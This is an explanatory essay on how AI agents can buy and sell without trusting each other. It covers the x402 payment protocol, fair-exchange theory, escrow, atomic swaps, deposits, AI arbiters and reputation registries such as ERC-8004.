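According to Hua and colleagues, people who hire AI agents today mostly pay the fee up front and bear whatever risk remains. The x402 protocol allows payment in much smaller steps. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced it in May 2025 and named it after the web's error code 402, "Payment Required" (*Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, 2026). A foundation with 40 members has overseen the standard since July 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026).

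A purchase of one data file would go roughly as follows, based on *x402 Specification v2* and the order of steps in Coinbase's documentation:

1. The buying agent asks the seller's server for the file with an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the currency, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. The agent signs an authorization to transfer that amount to that address, and repeats its request with the authorization attached.
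4. The server asks a *facilitator*, a service that handles the blockchain for it, to check the authorization. The facilitator confirms that the signature is valid, that the agent has enough money and that the payment matches the terms. It also simulates the transfer.
5. The server prepares the file and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. The server sends the file with a record of the payment.

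The signature covers the amount and the recipient, so nobody can alter either. Each authorization expires at a set time and contains a random number that works only once. The specification's example payment is one cent, expressed as 10,000 of the smallest units of USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. An agent that checks each file before requesting the next risks only the price of one file at a time. If it instead sends 1,000 requests at once at 26 cents each, it risks $260.

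Very small steps are practical only if the fees are even smaller. Circle, the company that issues USDC, says the fee for an ordinary blockchain transfer makes payments below one cent uneconomical. Its service groups many signed authorizations into one settlement to reduce the cost.

The protocol does not check whether the file is any good. In Coinbase's sequence, the money moves before the agent sees what it bought. The facilitator can't withhold the funds as an escrow service would because, as Cloudflare's documentation explains, it never holds them. Some software, such as one kit in the Hex package registry, doesn't settle a payment if the server returns an error, but a server that returns junk and reports success still gets paid. The payment flow in *x402 Specification v2* ends with settlement and has no step for a refund or a dispute.

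Sellers face risks too. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* traces several kinds of bug to the gap between checking a payment and settling it, which the designers left in to make the system fast. Facilitators add further weaknesses. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) set out eight security rules for them and found widespread violations. Four Pillars, a research firm, described a study of 15 major facilitators that found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which allowed theft or free purchases. The operators have since fixed some of these vulnerabilities.

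The "upto" scheme, an extension of x402, weakens the protection that small steps provide. The agent authorizes a maximum, and the seller deducts from it as the service is used. This suits work whose price is unknown in advance, but the agent should assume it could lose the whole maximum.

The protocol also does not track the agent's total spending. The specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the buying software, and the one-time number stops a seller from reusing an old authorization but not from asking for a new one. In tests reported in *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), AI agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller charged twice for the same data, and each of those payments was small and correctly signed.

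## Exchanging without either side going first

Splitting a deal into steps works only if the goods are useful in parts, and one side still has to take the last step without protection. Suppose the seller now offers its data as a single $4,000 file, which is worth $5,000 to the purchasing agent and costs $3,000 to make. The agent can lose $4,000 if it pays first, and the seller can lose the $3,000 it spent on the file if it delivers first.

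Changing who goes first only changes who bears the risk. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, staged failures in x402's reference software under both orders. In the default order, the service did the work and went unpaid in both cases designed to test for that. Requiring payment upfront fixed this, but the buyer then paid and got nothing in both cases designed to test for that failure.

Computer scientists call the general problem *fair exchange*. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three conditions for solving it. If both sides are honest and both items match their descriptions, each side must get the other's item. The exchange must always come to a definite end for an honest party, either success or cancellation. If anyone cheats, honest parties must not gain or lose anything valuable.

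### Why two parties cannot do it alone

Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other cannot meet these conditions by themselves. Suppose a sequence of messages could fairly exchange a file for a digital payment. The sequence has to end, so one message must be the first to give the buyer enough to reconstruct the file. A cautious seller sends that message only if it can already collect the payment, so the buyer must have handed over the payment in an earlier message. The seller could have stopped at that point and kept both the file and the payment, so the sequence was not fair.

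In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner proved that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party by relating it to the problem of getting separate computers to agree on one outcome when some may fail. Reliable clocks don't solve the problem, because a cheat can stay silent in the last round. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that even in a network with guaranteed timing, there is no solution unless everyone trusts some identified party beforehand.

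*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) explains that the 1980 result covers only exchanges in which one message turns a useless fragment into a complete signature. Its protocol avoids such a message by having the two sides reveal their secrets one bit at a time. If one side quits, each can work out the missing bits by trial and error, and the side that is one bit behind needs only about twice as much computing time.

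That holds only if the two sides have similar computing power. If the buyer's computers are 1,000 times faster, the buyer can quit at a point where it needs a day to find the missing bits and the seller needs nearly three years. Gradual release also doesn't show that the file is worth buying, so most practical solutions use a third party.

### Escrow

In the plainest solution, the third party holds both items:

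1. The buyer and seller agree on the price, a description of the file, a deadline and a way to check the file.
2. The buyer sends $4,000 to the escrow agent.
3. The seller sends it the file.
4. The escrow agent checks the payment and the file against what the two sides agreed.
5. If both pass, it forwards each item to the other side. If either fails or the deadline passes, it returns them.

Either side can stall until the deadline, but neither can take the other's item. If the escrow agent charges $40 and never makes a mistake, the buyer can lose only the fee, and the chance that the seller is honest at which the buyer breaks even falls from 0.80 to 0.04.

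Both sides now depend on the escrow agent, which could steal the money, copy the file, favor one side or go bankrupt. Pagnia and colleagues divide the trust both sides must place in the agent into trustworthiness (they know what procedure it will follow) and availability (it will eventually answer). The agent also has to take part in every deal, including the great majority in which nobody cheats.

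Many escrow services hold only the money and let the seller deliver directly to the buyer. This works for furniture, which the buyer can send back. But a buyer who rejects a data file can keep a copy, so the seller may lose the sale even though the buyer has what it wanted.

### Calling in the third party only for disputes

Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed *optimistic* fair exchange in 1997, in which the two sides deal directly and involve the third party only if something goes wrong. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* describes a related scheme with a judge whom honest signers never need to call and who can rule without keeping records of earlier verdicts.

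Pagnia and colleagues describe a version suited to the data purchase. The seller encrypts the file with a random key, then sends the buyer the encrypted file, a signed description of the goods, and a copy of the key that only the third party can unlock. The buyer pays, and the seller sends the key. If the key never comes, the buyer takes the locked copy to the third party, which unlocks it after making sure the seller is paid.

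A dishonest seller could have locked up a false key or encrypted a junk file. The third party can discover this by opening the file and comparing it with the signed description, but by then the seller may have the money. The scheme is therefore fully fair only if the third party can reverse the payment. Otherwise, the buyer has good evidence against the seller but has to sue to get the money back.

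Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, closed this gap for items that are themselves digital signatures, such as an electronic check and an airline ticket. If Ann has the check and Ben has the ticket, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Ann sends Ben her check, encrypted so that only the third party can open it. She also proves to him that a valid check is inside, without revealing it.
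2. Ben does the same with his ticket.
3. Ann sends the check itself.
4. Ben sends the ticket itself.

The proof uses random challenges. With 40 of them, a false item has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing, and the exchange takes only a few kilobytes of data.

If Ben gets no acceptable check in step 3, he deposits his ticket with the third party, which opens Ann's encrypted check for him. If Ann gets no ticket in step 4, the third party opens Ben's encrypted ticket for her. If Ben drops out before step 2 is complete, Ann can ask the third party to cancel. If Ben has already claimed the check, the third party gives Ann his ticket. Otherwise, it records the cancellation and refuses any later request from Ben.

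Earlier schemes relied on a time limit, which left one side waiting if it was long and exposed the other to being cheated if it was short. In this scheme, either side can force the exchange to end at any time by contacting the third party. The proof of security depends on the third party being honest and eventually available. When both sides are honest, they can also keep the items hidden from the third party.

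The method depends on a mathematical test for whether a signature is valid. No such test exists for whether a data file is accurate, although Asokan and colleagues mention a proposal to have an independent authority certify data before the exchange.

### Herstatt and delivery against payment

Banks face the same problem when they trade currencies. On June 26, 1974, West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank with large currency trades outstanding. The day's payments in German marks had finished, but it was still morning in New York. Some banks had already paid Herstatt in marks and were waiting for dollars. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York stopped making payments from Herstatt's account, leaving these banks exposed for the full value of their trades. Bankers still call this danger *Herstatt risk*.

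Securities markets keep either side from having to go first by using *delivery versus payment*, which links the systems that move securities and money so that neither transfer happens without the other. The settlement system controls the accounts holding the seller's bonds and the buyer's cash, and it moves them only after checking that both are there. Currency markets use the equivalent, payment versus payment. CLS Bank, which began operating in 2002, settles both sides of a currency trade together on its own books.

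A bank can still fail to put in its money, in which case the trade doesn't settle. The other side keeps its own money but may have to replace the deal at a worse price. If the exchange rate has moved 1% against it, replacing a $4 million trade costs $40,000, whereas it could have lost the full $4 million if it had paid first. Both banks still have to trust the settlement institution and the law that makes its transfers final. CLS covers only some currencies and institutions, so banks still settle many trades one side at a time.

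These systems have an easier job than an escrow agent for data because nobody needs to inspect what is exchanged. Dollars are interchangeable, and the register shows who owns a bond.

### Swaps with a hash and a time limit

Two traders can swap digital currencies without a settlement institution if both currencies run on blockchains that support conditional payments. The method uses a *hash*, a short code that anyone can compute from a secret but nobody can feasibly turn back into the secret. Singh and Mandal (2025), in *4-Swap*, trace it to a proposal that Tier Nolan made on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. Suppose Ann has $4,000 of bitcoin and wants the same value of ether from Ben:

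1. Ann picks a secret and sends Ben its hash.
2. She locks her bitcoin on its blockchain. Ben can take it by presenting the secret, but after 48 hours Ann can take it back.
3. Ben checks this and locks his ether under the same hash, with a limit of 24 hours.
4. Ann takes the ether, which makes her secret public.
5. Ben uses the secret to take the bitcoin.

The difference between the time limits protects Ben. If Ann waits until the 23rd hour to take the ether, he still has more than a day to claim the bitcoin. If both limits were 24 hours, Ann could take the ether at the last moment and then recover her bitcoin before Ben could act.

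*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) extended the method to many parties, such as a ring of three traders who each pay the next. All the transfers happen if everyone follows the rules, and nobody who follows them ends up worse off if others don't. Herlihy showed that these guarantees are possible only if a chain of transfers leads from every party to every other.

The two blockchains act as the trusted third party, and Ann and Ben both rely on them to release coins under the stated conditions and to record transactions promptly. Singh and Mandal describe how that can fail. When Ann tries to take the ether, Ben can read her secret before the network confirms her claim. He can then bribe the *miners*, who decide which transactions to record, to ignore her claim until the 24 hours are up. Ben uses the secret to take the bitcoin and also recovers his ether, so Ann loses all $4,000. One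 defense lets the miners seize the coins if someone attempts this, so they gain more by exposing the cheat than by taking the bribe.

Swaps also have practical drawbacks. According to *Bitcoin Cross-Chain Bridge* (2025), traders must find a new counterparty for each swap and usually wait for several confirmations on each blockchain. Both traders must also stay online, because Ben loses his ether if he fails to claim the bitcoin in time.

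### Griefing

Someone who can't steal the other side's money may still be able to tie it up, which is called *griefing*. If Ann locks her bitcoin and Ben disappears, she has to wait 48 hours to get it back. If both lock their coins and Ann never reveals the secret, Ben has to wait 24 hours to get his back. In either case, the one who walks away pays almost nothing.

Lost interest is the smallest part of the harm. At 10% a year, tying up $4,000 for two days costs about $2. The delay also gives the other side a free choice. Once Ben has locked his ether, Ann can watch the exchange rate for a day, then complete the swap if ether rises or let it lapse if ether falls. If the rate typically moves 3% a day, that choice is worth nearly $50 by a standard approximation from option pricing. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (2022) distinguishes traders who back out because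 the price has moved from malicious ones who only want to immobilize the other side's coins.

Griefing can stop an agent that follows strict exposure limits from trading. If the agent limits its total outstanding to $2,500, an attacker with seven names could accept six $400 orders and one $100 order through escrow and deliver nothing. The agent would get all its money back at the deadline, but until then it could not trade with anyone else.

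Shorter deadlines limit the damage, though they also leave less time for honest delays. Another remedy is to charge traders for quitting. In Xue and Herlihy's *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (2021), each trader puts up a premium, which the other side collects if that trader quits. Suppose Ann puts up $100 and Ben $40. If Ben leaves after Ann has locked her bitcoin, she receives his $40. If Ann leaves after both have locked their coins, each gets the other's premium, so she loses $60 overall.

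The premiums create a smaller version of the same problem, because one trader has to lock up a premium first. Xue and Herlihy conclude that traders can make the risk as small as they like but can't eliminate it. Their method also raises the number of blockchain transactions from four to six. Singh and Mandal bring the number back to four by combining each trader's premium with the main sum. They assume traders want to make money, so their method offers less protection from an attacker willing to pay $60 to keep a rival's $4,000 idle.

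### Who decides that the goods are good?

An escrow agent can hold $4,000 perfectly and still pay it to a seller of junk. It can also refuse to pay for a good file. The two errors have different victims. If the escrow approves a bad file with probability *α*, a cheat whose junk costs nothing to make expects to earn 4,000*α*. If it refuses a good file with probability *β*, an honest seller who can't sell the file elsewhere expects to earn

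4,000(1 − *β*) − 3,000

A seller earns more by being honest than by cheating only if *α* + *β* is less than 0.25, the seller's profit as a share of the price. Tightening the check doesn't help if, for every extra bad file it rejects, it also rejects an extra good one. When sellers have thin margins, the check must be especially accurate, or escrow will attract dishonest sellers and drive away honest ones.

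**Automatic checks** are the most reliable where they apply. A buyer of a standard software package can compare its copy's hash with a published value. Sun and colleagues tested a similar check with ERC-8183, a draft standard for escrow between AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. A client locks up the payment, a provider submits its work, and an *evaluator* chosen by the client approves or rejects it. The test jobs were to hash documents, so software could recompute the right answer exactly.

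When the evaluator had sole discretion, the escrow paid for all 12 of the bad submissions in the test and only eight of the 16 good ones. Requiring an automatic check stopped all the bad payments, but eight good submissions still went unpaid because only the evaluator could start the check. When the provider could start it too, the escrow paid for all 16 good submissions. The results show that a provider needs both an accurate check and a way to get it run before the money goes back to the client. The researchers built these cases to expose failures, so the proportions don't measure how often evaluators misbehave.

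Exact checks can also reject correct work because of its format. In another test, AI models found the correct hash in all 64 attempts, but nine of their final answers did not follow the strict format. A simple program that extracted the hash from the surrounding text recovered all nine.

A data file is harder to check than a hash. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a text about certain subjects and tests it for a set of keywords. A seller who sees the test can pass it by stringing the keywords together. The buyer can also cheat, by writing a test that secretly sends them the file and then reports a failure. Running the test in an environment with no outside communication makes this harder, but it also rules out tests that need to consult an outside source.

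Random sampling keeps the seller from knowing in advance which records will be checked. The seller first commits to an encrypted file, and the buyer then picks 20 records at random for the escrow agent to open. If a fifth of the records are junk, the chance that all 20 look good is about 1%. If only one record in a hundred is junk, the chance is about 82%. Sampling is therefore better at catching widespread fraud than rare defects, and someone still has to be able to recognize a bad record.

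**Buyer approval** lets the party that best knows what it wanted decide, but that party also gains by refusing. An agent that has received a $5,000 file can reject it, recover its $4,000 and keep a copy. If the escrow refunds a buyer who hasn't responded by the deadline, the buyer can cheat by doing nothing. If it pays the seller instead, the seller can send junk and hope the buyer doesn't check in time. ERC-8183 refunds the client, so a provider who has done good work depends on the evaluator to respond before the deadline.

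Approval by the buyer works better when the buyer has no use for an item it rejects, or when it will need the seller again. It works badly for information that goes out of date. Pagnia and colleagues point out that only the receiver knows when a stock price arrived, so nobody else can tell whether a complaint about lateness is true.

**Arbiters** have no direct stake in the outcome, but they have to judge from the evidence they receive. Sun and colleagues tested AI models as arbiters. Each model scored the same 120 answers to users' requests, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human ratings of helpfulness, which put 48 answers as good enough to approve and 72 as not. The table shows the results for four of Alibaba's Qwen models and what the same error rates would mean for the $4,000 file.

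| AI arbiter | Bad answers approved | Good answers not approved | Honest seller's expected profit | Cheat's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 | 4 of 48 | $667 | $3,167 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 17 of 48 | −$417 | $1,556 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 | 19 of 48 | −$583 | $1,056 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 | 25 of 48 | −$1,083 | $889 |

With any of these arbiters, the cheat would do better than the honest seller. Even with Qwen3.5 9B, which had the lowest combined error rate across the two groups, the buyer would need a 66% chance that the seller was honest, compared with 4% under a perfect escrow with the same $40 fee. The models that approved fewer bad answers also rejected more good ones.

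The comparison is rough. Helpfulness is partly a matter of taste, and many of the bad answers were only slightly below the cutoff, so an arbiter should do better at spotting an empty file. But nobody in the test was trying to fool the models, as a seller with $4,000 at stake would.

Adding arbiters had limited benefit. Sun and colleagues paired Qwen3.5 9B with Google's Gemma 4 E4B and required both to approve. The number of bad answers approved fell only from 19 to 17, and the other two missed approval only because Gemma returned no usable vote. Adding a third model and requiring a majority raised the number to 34. Requiring all three to agree cut it to 13, but left more good answers without approval.

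Models often make the same mistakes, which limits what a committee can do. If each pair of arbiters has errors with correlation *ρ*, then *n* of them give an average vote about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, seven arbiters are worth 1.75, and no number of them is worth more than two. An agent should therefore look for arbiters that use different evidence and methods. It also has to consider bribery, which arbiters' deposits can discourage only if someone can later prove that a verdict was wrong.

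An arbiter may also fail to decide. One model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it reached its output limit before finishing. Under ERC-8183, the client would get a refund each time, even if the provider's work was good.

### Whether smart contracts remove the need for trust

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it under set conditions. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that smart contracts suit AI agents, which nobody can sue or imprison. Xu describes a smart contract as "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system" at once. Two agents who use one need to trust only the code and the blockchain that runs it.

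The claim is strongest for holding money. A correctly written contract removes a real danger of ordinary escrow, which is that the agent may steal the deposit or favor a friend. Sun and colleagues passed the AI arbiters' verdicts through an ERC-8183 escrow in 3,840 settlements, and the escrow followed the verdict every time, so it also paid out on every mistaken approval.

Replacing the court is harder. In Xu's example, an agent sells a computation and submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work. A contract can verify such a proof without relying on anyone's judgment. But as Sun and colleagues note, the proof shows that the work is acceptable only if the statement it proves captures what the buyer asked for. A seller could prove that it ran the agreed data-cleaning program even if the input data were false.

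A contract gets facts from outside the blockchain through an *oracle*, a service that fetches data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can guarantee which website a weather report came from, but not that it is raining. The buyer and seller therefore have to trust the website, or the arbiter if the contract relies on one instead.

The public record of an ERC-8183 job shows who approved it and when, but not whether the file was good or worthless. Anyone who judges a seller by its past approvals is also relying on whoever gave them.

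Sun and colleagues assessed 12 systems and standards for agent commerce and found that none fully guaranteed that bad work would fail its check. Seven guaranteed this only under extra assumptions, such as honest evaluators or trustworthy hardware, and five did not guarantee it at all. For the data file, a smart contract could hold the $4,000, enforce the deadline and confirm that the delivered file is the one the seller committed to. The buyer would still need someone competent to judge the sampled records, and would bear the loss if that judgment was wrong. The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues propose for work by AI agents, therefore adds an underwriter to escrow for jobs that put more than the fee at risk.

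## Deposits, collateral and reputation

An agent can rely on a seller it does not trust if the seller would lose more by cheating than it would gain. When the agent buys data batch by batch, the seller can save $300 by not delivering the last batch. If the seller has put up *collateral*, something of value that it forfeits if it defaults, it must weigh that saving against the chance of losing the collateral. The simplest form of collateral is a cash deposit.

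### How large a deposit must be

Let *D* be the deposit, *q* the chance that a seller who defaults will forfeit it, and *g* the gain from defaulting. Cheating does not pay if

*qD* ≥ *g*

With a 75% chance of forfeiture, a $300 temptation requires a $400 deposit. If the agent prepaid for all ten batches, the temptation would be $3,000 and the deposit would have to be $4,000, as much as the whole purchase.

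A cheat loses its deposit only if someone notices the default and can prove it. If the agent can prove only a quarter of defaults, it needs a $1,200 deposit, and if it can prove none, no deposit is large enough. Sun and colleagues derive a similar condition for evaluators who approve work before an escrow pays for it. If payment requires *t* approvals and each false approval has a chance *q* of being penalized, each evaluator's deposit must exceed *g*/(*tq*) to make bribery unprofitable, where *g* is the value of the fraud. For a $4,000 fraud with three approvals and a 50% chance of a penalty, that is about $2,667 each. When quality is a matter of judgment, though, there may be no evidence to justify a penalty.

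Honest sellers can also lose deposits by mistake. If that happens with probability *w*, the condition becomes (*q* − *w*)*D* ≥ *g*. At a 5% error rate, the data seller has to deposit $429 and can expect to lose about $21 of its $100 profit on each batch. Above an error rate of about 19%, any deposit large enough to deter cheating also takes all of an honest seller's expected profit.

The deposit must also be reserved for one deal. A seller who shows the same $400 to ten buyers and cheats all of them saves $3,000 and loses at most $400.

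If the forfeited deposit goes to the agent, its average loss to a cheat falls from $400 to $100 a batch, and the chance of honesty it needs to break even falls from 0.80 to 0.50. But the agent then has a reason to complain about good batches.

### Hostages in trade

Rulers once handed over hostages to show that they would keep their promises. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that businesses do much the same. He was concerned with investments that have little value outside one relationship. For example, a supplier might buy a machine to serve a single customer and be left with it if the customer cancels.

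Williamson (1985) models this problem in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. The buyer places an order, the supplier invests, and the buyer then learns how much the product is worth to it and either confirms or cancels. Suppose the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The supplier's special equipment costs $100, and making the product costs another $300. Competition keeps the price at the level where suppliers break even.

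| Arrangement | Price | Chance the buyer takes delivery | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostage | $500 | 50% | $125 |
| $100 hostage, worth $100 to the supplier | $400 | 70% | $145 |
| $100 hostage, worth nothing to the supplier | $455 | 64% | $108 |

Without a hostage, the supplier charges $500 to recover the cost of its equipment from the orders that go ahead. The buyer then cancels whenever the product is worth less than $500 to it, even though making it costs only $300. If the buyer instead offers a hostage of $100 in cash, which it forfeits when it cancels, the price drops to $400 and the buyer takes every product worth more than $300 to it. The buyer therefore gains by offering the hostage, even though it sometimes forfeits the $100.

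Cash seems the ideal hostage in this model, where a hostage is something the buyer forfeits by breaking the contract, but a supplier who values the hostage may try to seize it. Williamson describes suppliers who follow the letter of a contract but withhold information or do the bare minimum to make the buyer break the contract. A supplier could also claim to have bought the equipment, spend much less, and then use a technicality to keep the money. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because her captors have less reason to keep her.

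A hostage that only its owner values can still help screen out buyers who expect to default. But it does not compensate the supplier for a cancellation, and in the example the buyer would do better with no hostage. Williamson's other remedies include knowledgeable arbitrators and having both sides put specialized assets at risk. For instance, a buyer who has built its own facilities for selling the product is less likely to cancel, and the supplier cannot seize those facilities by inventing a breach.

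### When both sides put up deposits

Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Idea* describes a scheme in which a smart contract holds deposits from both sides. For a $400 batch of data, the buyer pays in $800 (the price plus a $400 deposit) and the seller pays in a $400 deposit. Each then reports whether the seller delivered. If both report a delivery, the seller receives $800 and the buyer $400. If both report no delivery, each gets its money back. If they disagree, the contract destroys all $1,200.

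*The exploding Nash 2-of-2 NashX equilibrium* argues that neither party can gain by cheating under this kind of arrangement, because either can destroy the money. That is true only if the victim is willing to destroy it. Suppose the seller sends nothing but reports a delivery. The buyer loses $800 by contradicting the seller and $400 by going along with the lie. A buyer who cares only about money goes along, and the seller gains $400. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (2021) identifies this as a major flaw in such schemes.

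The buyer can use the same trick if it reports first, by claiming that nothing arrived after it has received a good batch. The seller, which has already spent $300 on the data, loses $700 if it contradicts the buyer and $300 if it gives in. Whichever side first makes a report that the other cannot get changed has the advantage.

Extortion is still risky for the seller, because some buyers would rather destroy the money than give in. If a buyer refuses with probability *r*, a seller who tries extortion expects to make 400(1 − *r*) − 400*r* dollars, compared with $100 from honest delivery. Extortion is more profitable than honest delivery only if *r* is below 37.5%, so buyers who refuse at their own expense help protect other buyers.

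The extortionist can also offer a compromise. Bisq's *Proposal for new trade protocol without the need for arbitrators*, written for a peer-to-peer bitcoin exchange, gives an example in which each side has deposited 0.1 bitcoin and the buyer has paid $6,000 for one bitcoin. The seller already has the $6,000 and risks only its 0.1 bitcoin deposit, while the buyer is waiting for 1.1 bitcoin. The seller can offer the buyer 0.6 bitcoin or nothing, and a buyer who thinks only of the money will accept the 0.6. If the buyer's deposit were raised to 1.1 bitcoin, each side would have 1.1 bitcoin to lose before the buyer pays, but after the payment the buyer would have 2.1 at stake and the seller still only 0.1.

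Deposits from both sides work better when there is an independent way to tell who is lying. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) proposes an escrow for digital goods in which the smart contract can detect a false delivery. It then takes the seller's deposit and refunds the buyer. A buyer who makes a false complaint loses their deposit and still pays for the goods. If the buyer never responds, though, all the money stays locked permanently.

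*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) describes a contract in which an arbiter settles disputes and each side bets that it can convince the arbiter. In a simplified version for the $400 batch, the loser forfeits its bet and the arbiter sides with the honest party 80% of the time. Lying is then unprofitable if the bet is more than $100, and disputing is worthwhile for the honest party if the bet is less than $1,600. If the arbiter does no better than a coin toss, both limits are $400, so no bet meets both conditions. The paper likewise proves only a weaker form of security in that case.

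### Reputation as a deposit of future profit

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler asked in 1981 how buyers could rely on sellers if no court or other third party enforced contracts. They answered that a seller who charges more than its costs would lose future profits by cheating. Those profits work like a deposit, except that the seller never has to hand over any money.

How much the seller values them depends on its *discount factor*, δ, which is what a dollar of profit from the next sale is worth to it today. The factor is below one because the seller has to wait for the next sale and because that sale may never happen. If each sale brings a profit π, and customers leave for good after a default, honesty pays when

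π × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*

which means that δ must be at least *g*/(*g* + π). For the data seller, this gives the same 0.75 as the earlier condition for open-ended orders. If customers find out about only half of all defaults, δ must be at least 0.86.

The required δ also depends on the price. If the agent bargains the price of a batch down to $310, the seller's profit falls to $10 but it can still save $300 by cheating, so δ must be at least 0.97. An agent that always chooses the cheapest seller may therefore be choosing the one with the least reason to stay honest.

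Williamson objects that Klein and Leffler's method secures quality but makes production inefficient, and that hostages avoid this inefficiency. He also discusses Klein's example of a company that rents premises to its franchisees on short leases. A franchisee that skimps on quality can lose the lease and the money it spent fitting out the premises. This works only if the franchisee cannot recover that money by selling the business to someone else.

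Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood measured the value of a seller's reputation in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual identity and others under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more under the established identity. The same premium on a $400 batch of data would be about $32. The result comes from one dealer and one kind of product, so it is only a rough guide to other markets.

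### Building a good record in order to cheat

A seller's reputation protects its customers only if it is worth more to the seller than what the seller could steal. At a discount factor of 0.95, a profit of $100 a batch makes the data seller's future business worth $1,900. That is enough to protect the purchase of a single batch, but not a prepayment for all ten, because the seller could then save $3,000 by disappearing. This is true even if the seller has already sold a thousand single batches honestly.

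Evolution, an online black market, held customers' bitcoin in escrow. In March 2015, after more than a year of trading, its administrators shut it down and vanished with bitcoin worth an estimated $12 million. When a business holds other people's money, a better reputation attracts more deposits and so gives it more to steal. An agent with $400 in such an escrow should ask whether the operator would earn more from future fees than it could take by stealing all its customers' deposits at once.

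### Free identities and the price of being new

If a cheat can return under a new name, it loses only the difference between what it earned with its old record and what it can earn as a newcomer. That difference is zero if buyers treat newcomers the same as everyone else. *Cheap Pseudonyms* describes the problem as people being able to discard negative feedback.

Friedman and Resnick found in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (2001) that a large degree of cooperation can still emerge if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with established reputations. The dues must cost a returning cheat at least $300 to deter a $300 theft that buyers are certain to discover. Buyers might, for example, pay newcomers $30 less for each of their first ten batches. At the eBay premium, a seller who started again would also take about ten sales to lose $300.

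Honest newcomers have to pay these dues too, because buyers cannot tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick describe this as an inherent social cost, which includes the trade lost when honest people decide starting is not worth it.

*Cheap Pseudonyms* discusses charging for identities and having people commit to keeping one. An entry fee works like a non-refundable deposit. A cheat pays it again each time it returns under a new identity, while an honest seller pays it once. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each AI agent's identity to a verified person, so that others can see when many agents have the same owner. They report that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

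### Reputation registries for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for looking up unfamiliar AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three public registries to record agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work. Under their proposal, an agent could rely on feedback when little was at stake and ask for stronger evidence when the risk was greater. The identity and feedback registries have been running since January 2026. According to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004*, the developers withdrew the registry for independent checks to rework it.

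The registries contained more than 550,000 identities by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the 173,473 identities registered on three blockchains by mid-May, along with their feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
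| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Scores are easy to fake because almost anyone can leave feedback. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. For the median agent, one top rating was enough to push the average above 90 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues also calculated that a single extreme rating would reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero.

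They identified coordinated reviewers by tracing which account first sent each reviewer money. A shared source of funds does not prove that reviewers are working together, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels. The lack of evidence behind the feedback is harder to dispute, because at least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Sun and colleagues found 980 pieces of feedback on the first 10,000 Ethereum identities, and one account had written 645 of them.

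Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction, using medians instead of averages, and limiting each reviewer's influence. Proof of payment would make fake feedback more expensive, but perhaps not by much. A seller can pay itself from another account and lose only the fees.

Even genuine records may not provide much security. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents. An agent with so little business has hardly any future profit to lose by cheating on a $400 order.

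AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, is meant to limit how much a cheat can steal through false identities without having to detect them. Each agent puts a dollar limit on its trust in others, and a payment goes through only if a chain from the payer to the recipient has enough unused trust. Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a cheat. The cheat can create thousands of identities that trust each other without limit, but together they can never put more than $20 of honest agents' money at risk. A payment uses up trust until the buyer leaves feedback. Good feedback restores the trust, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

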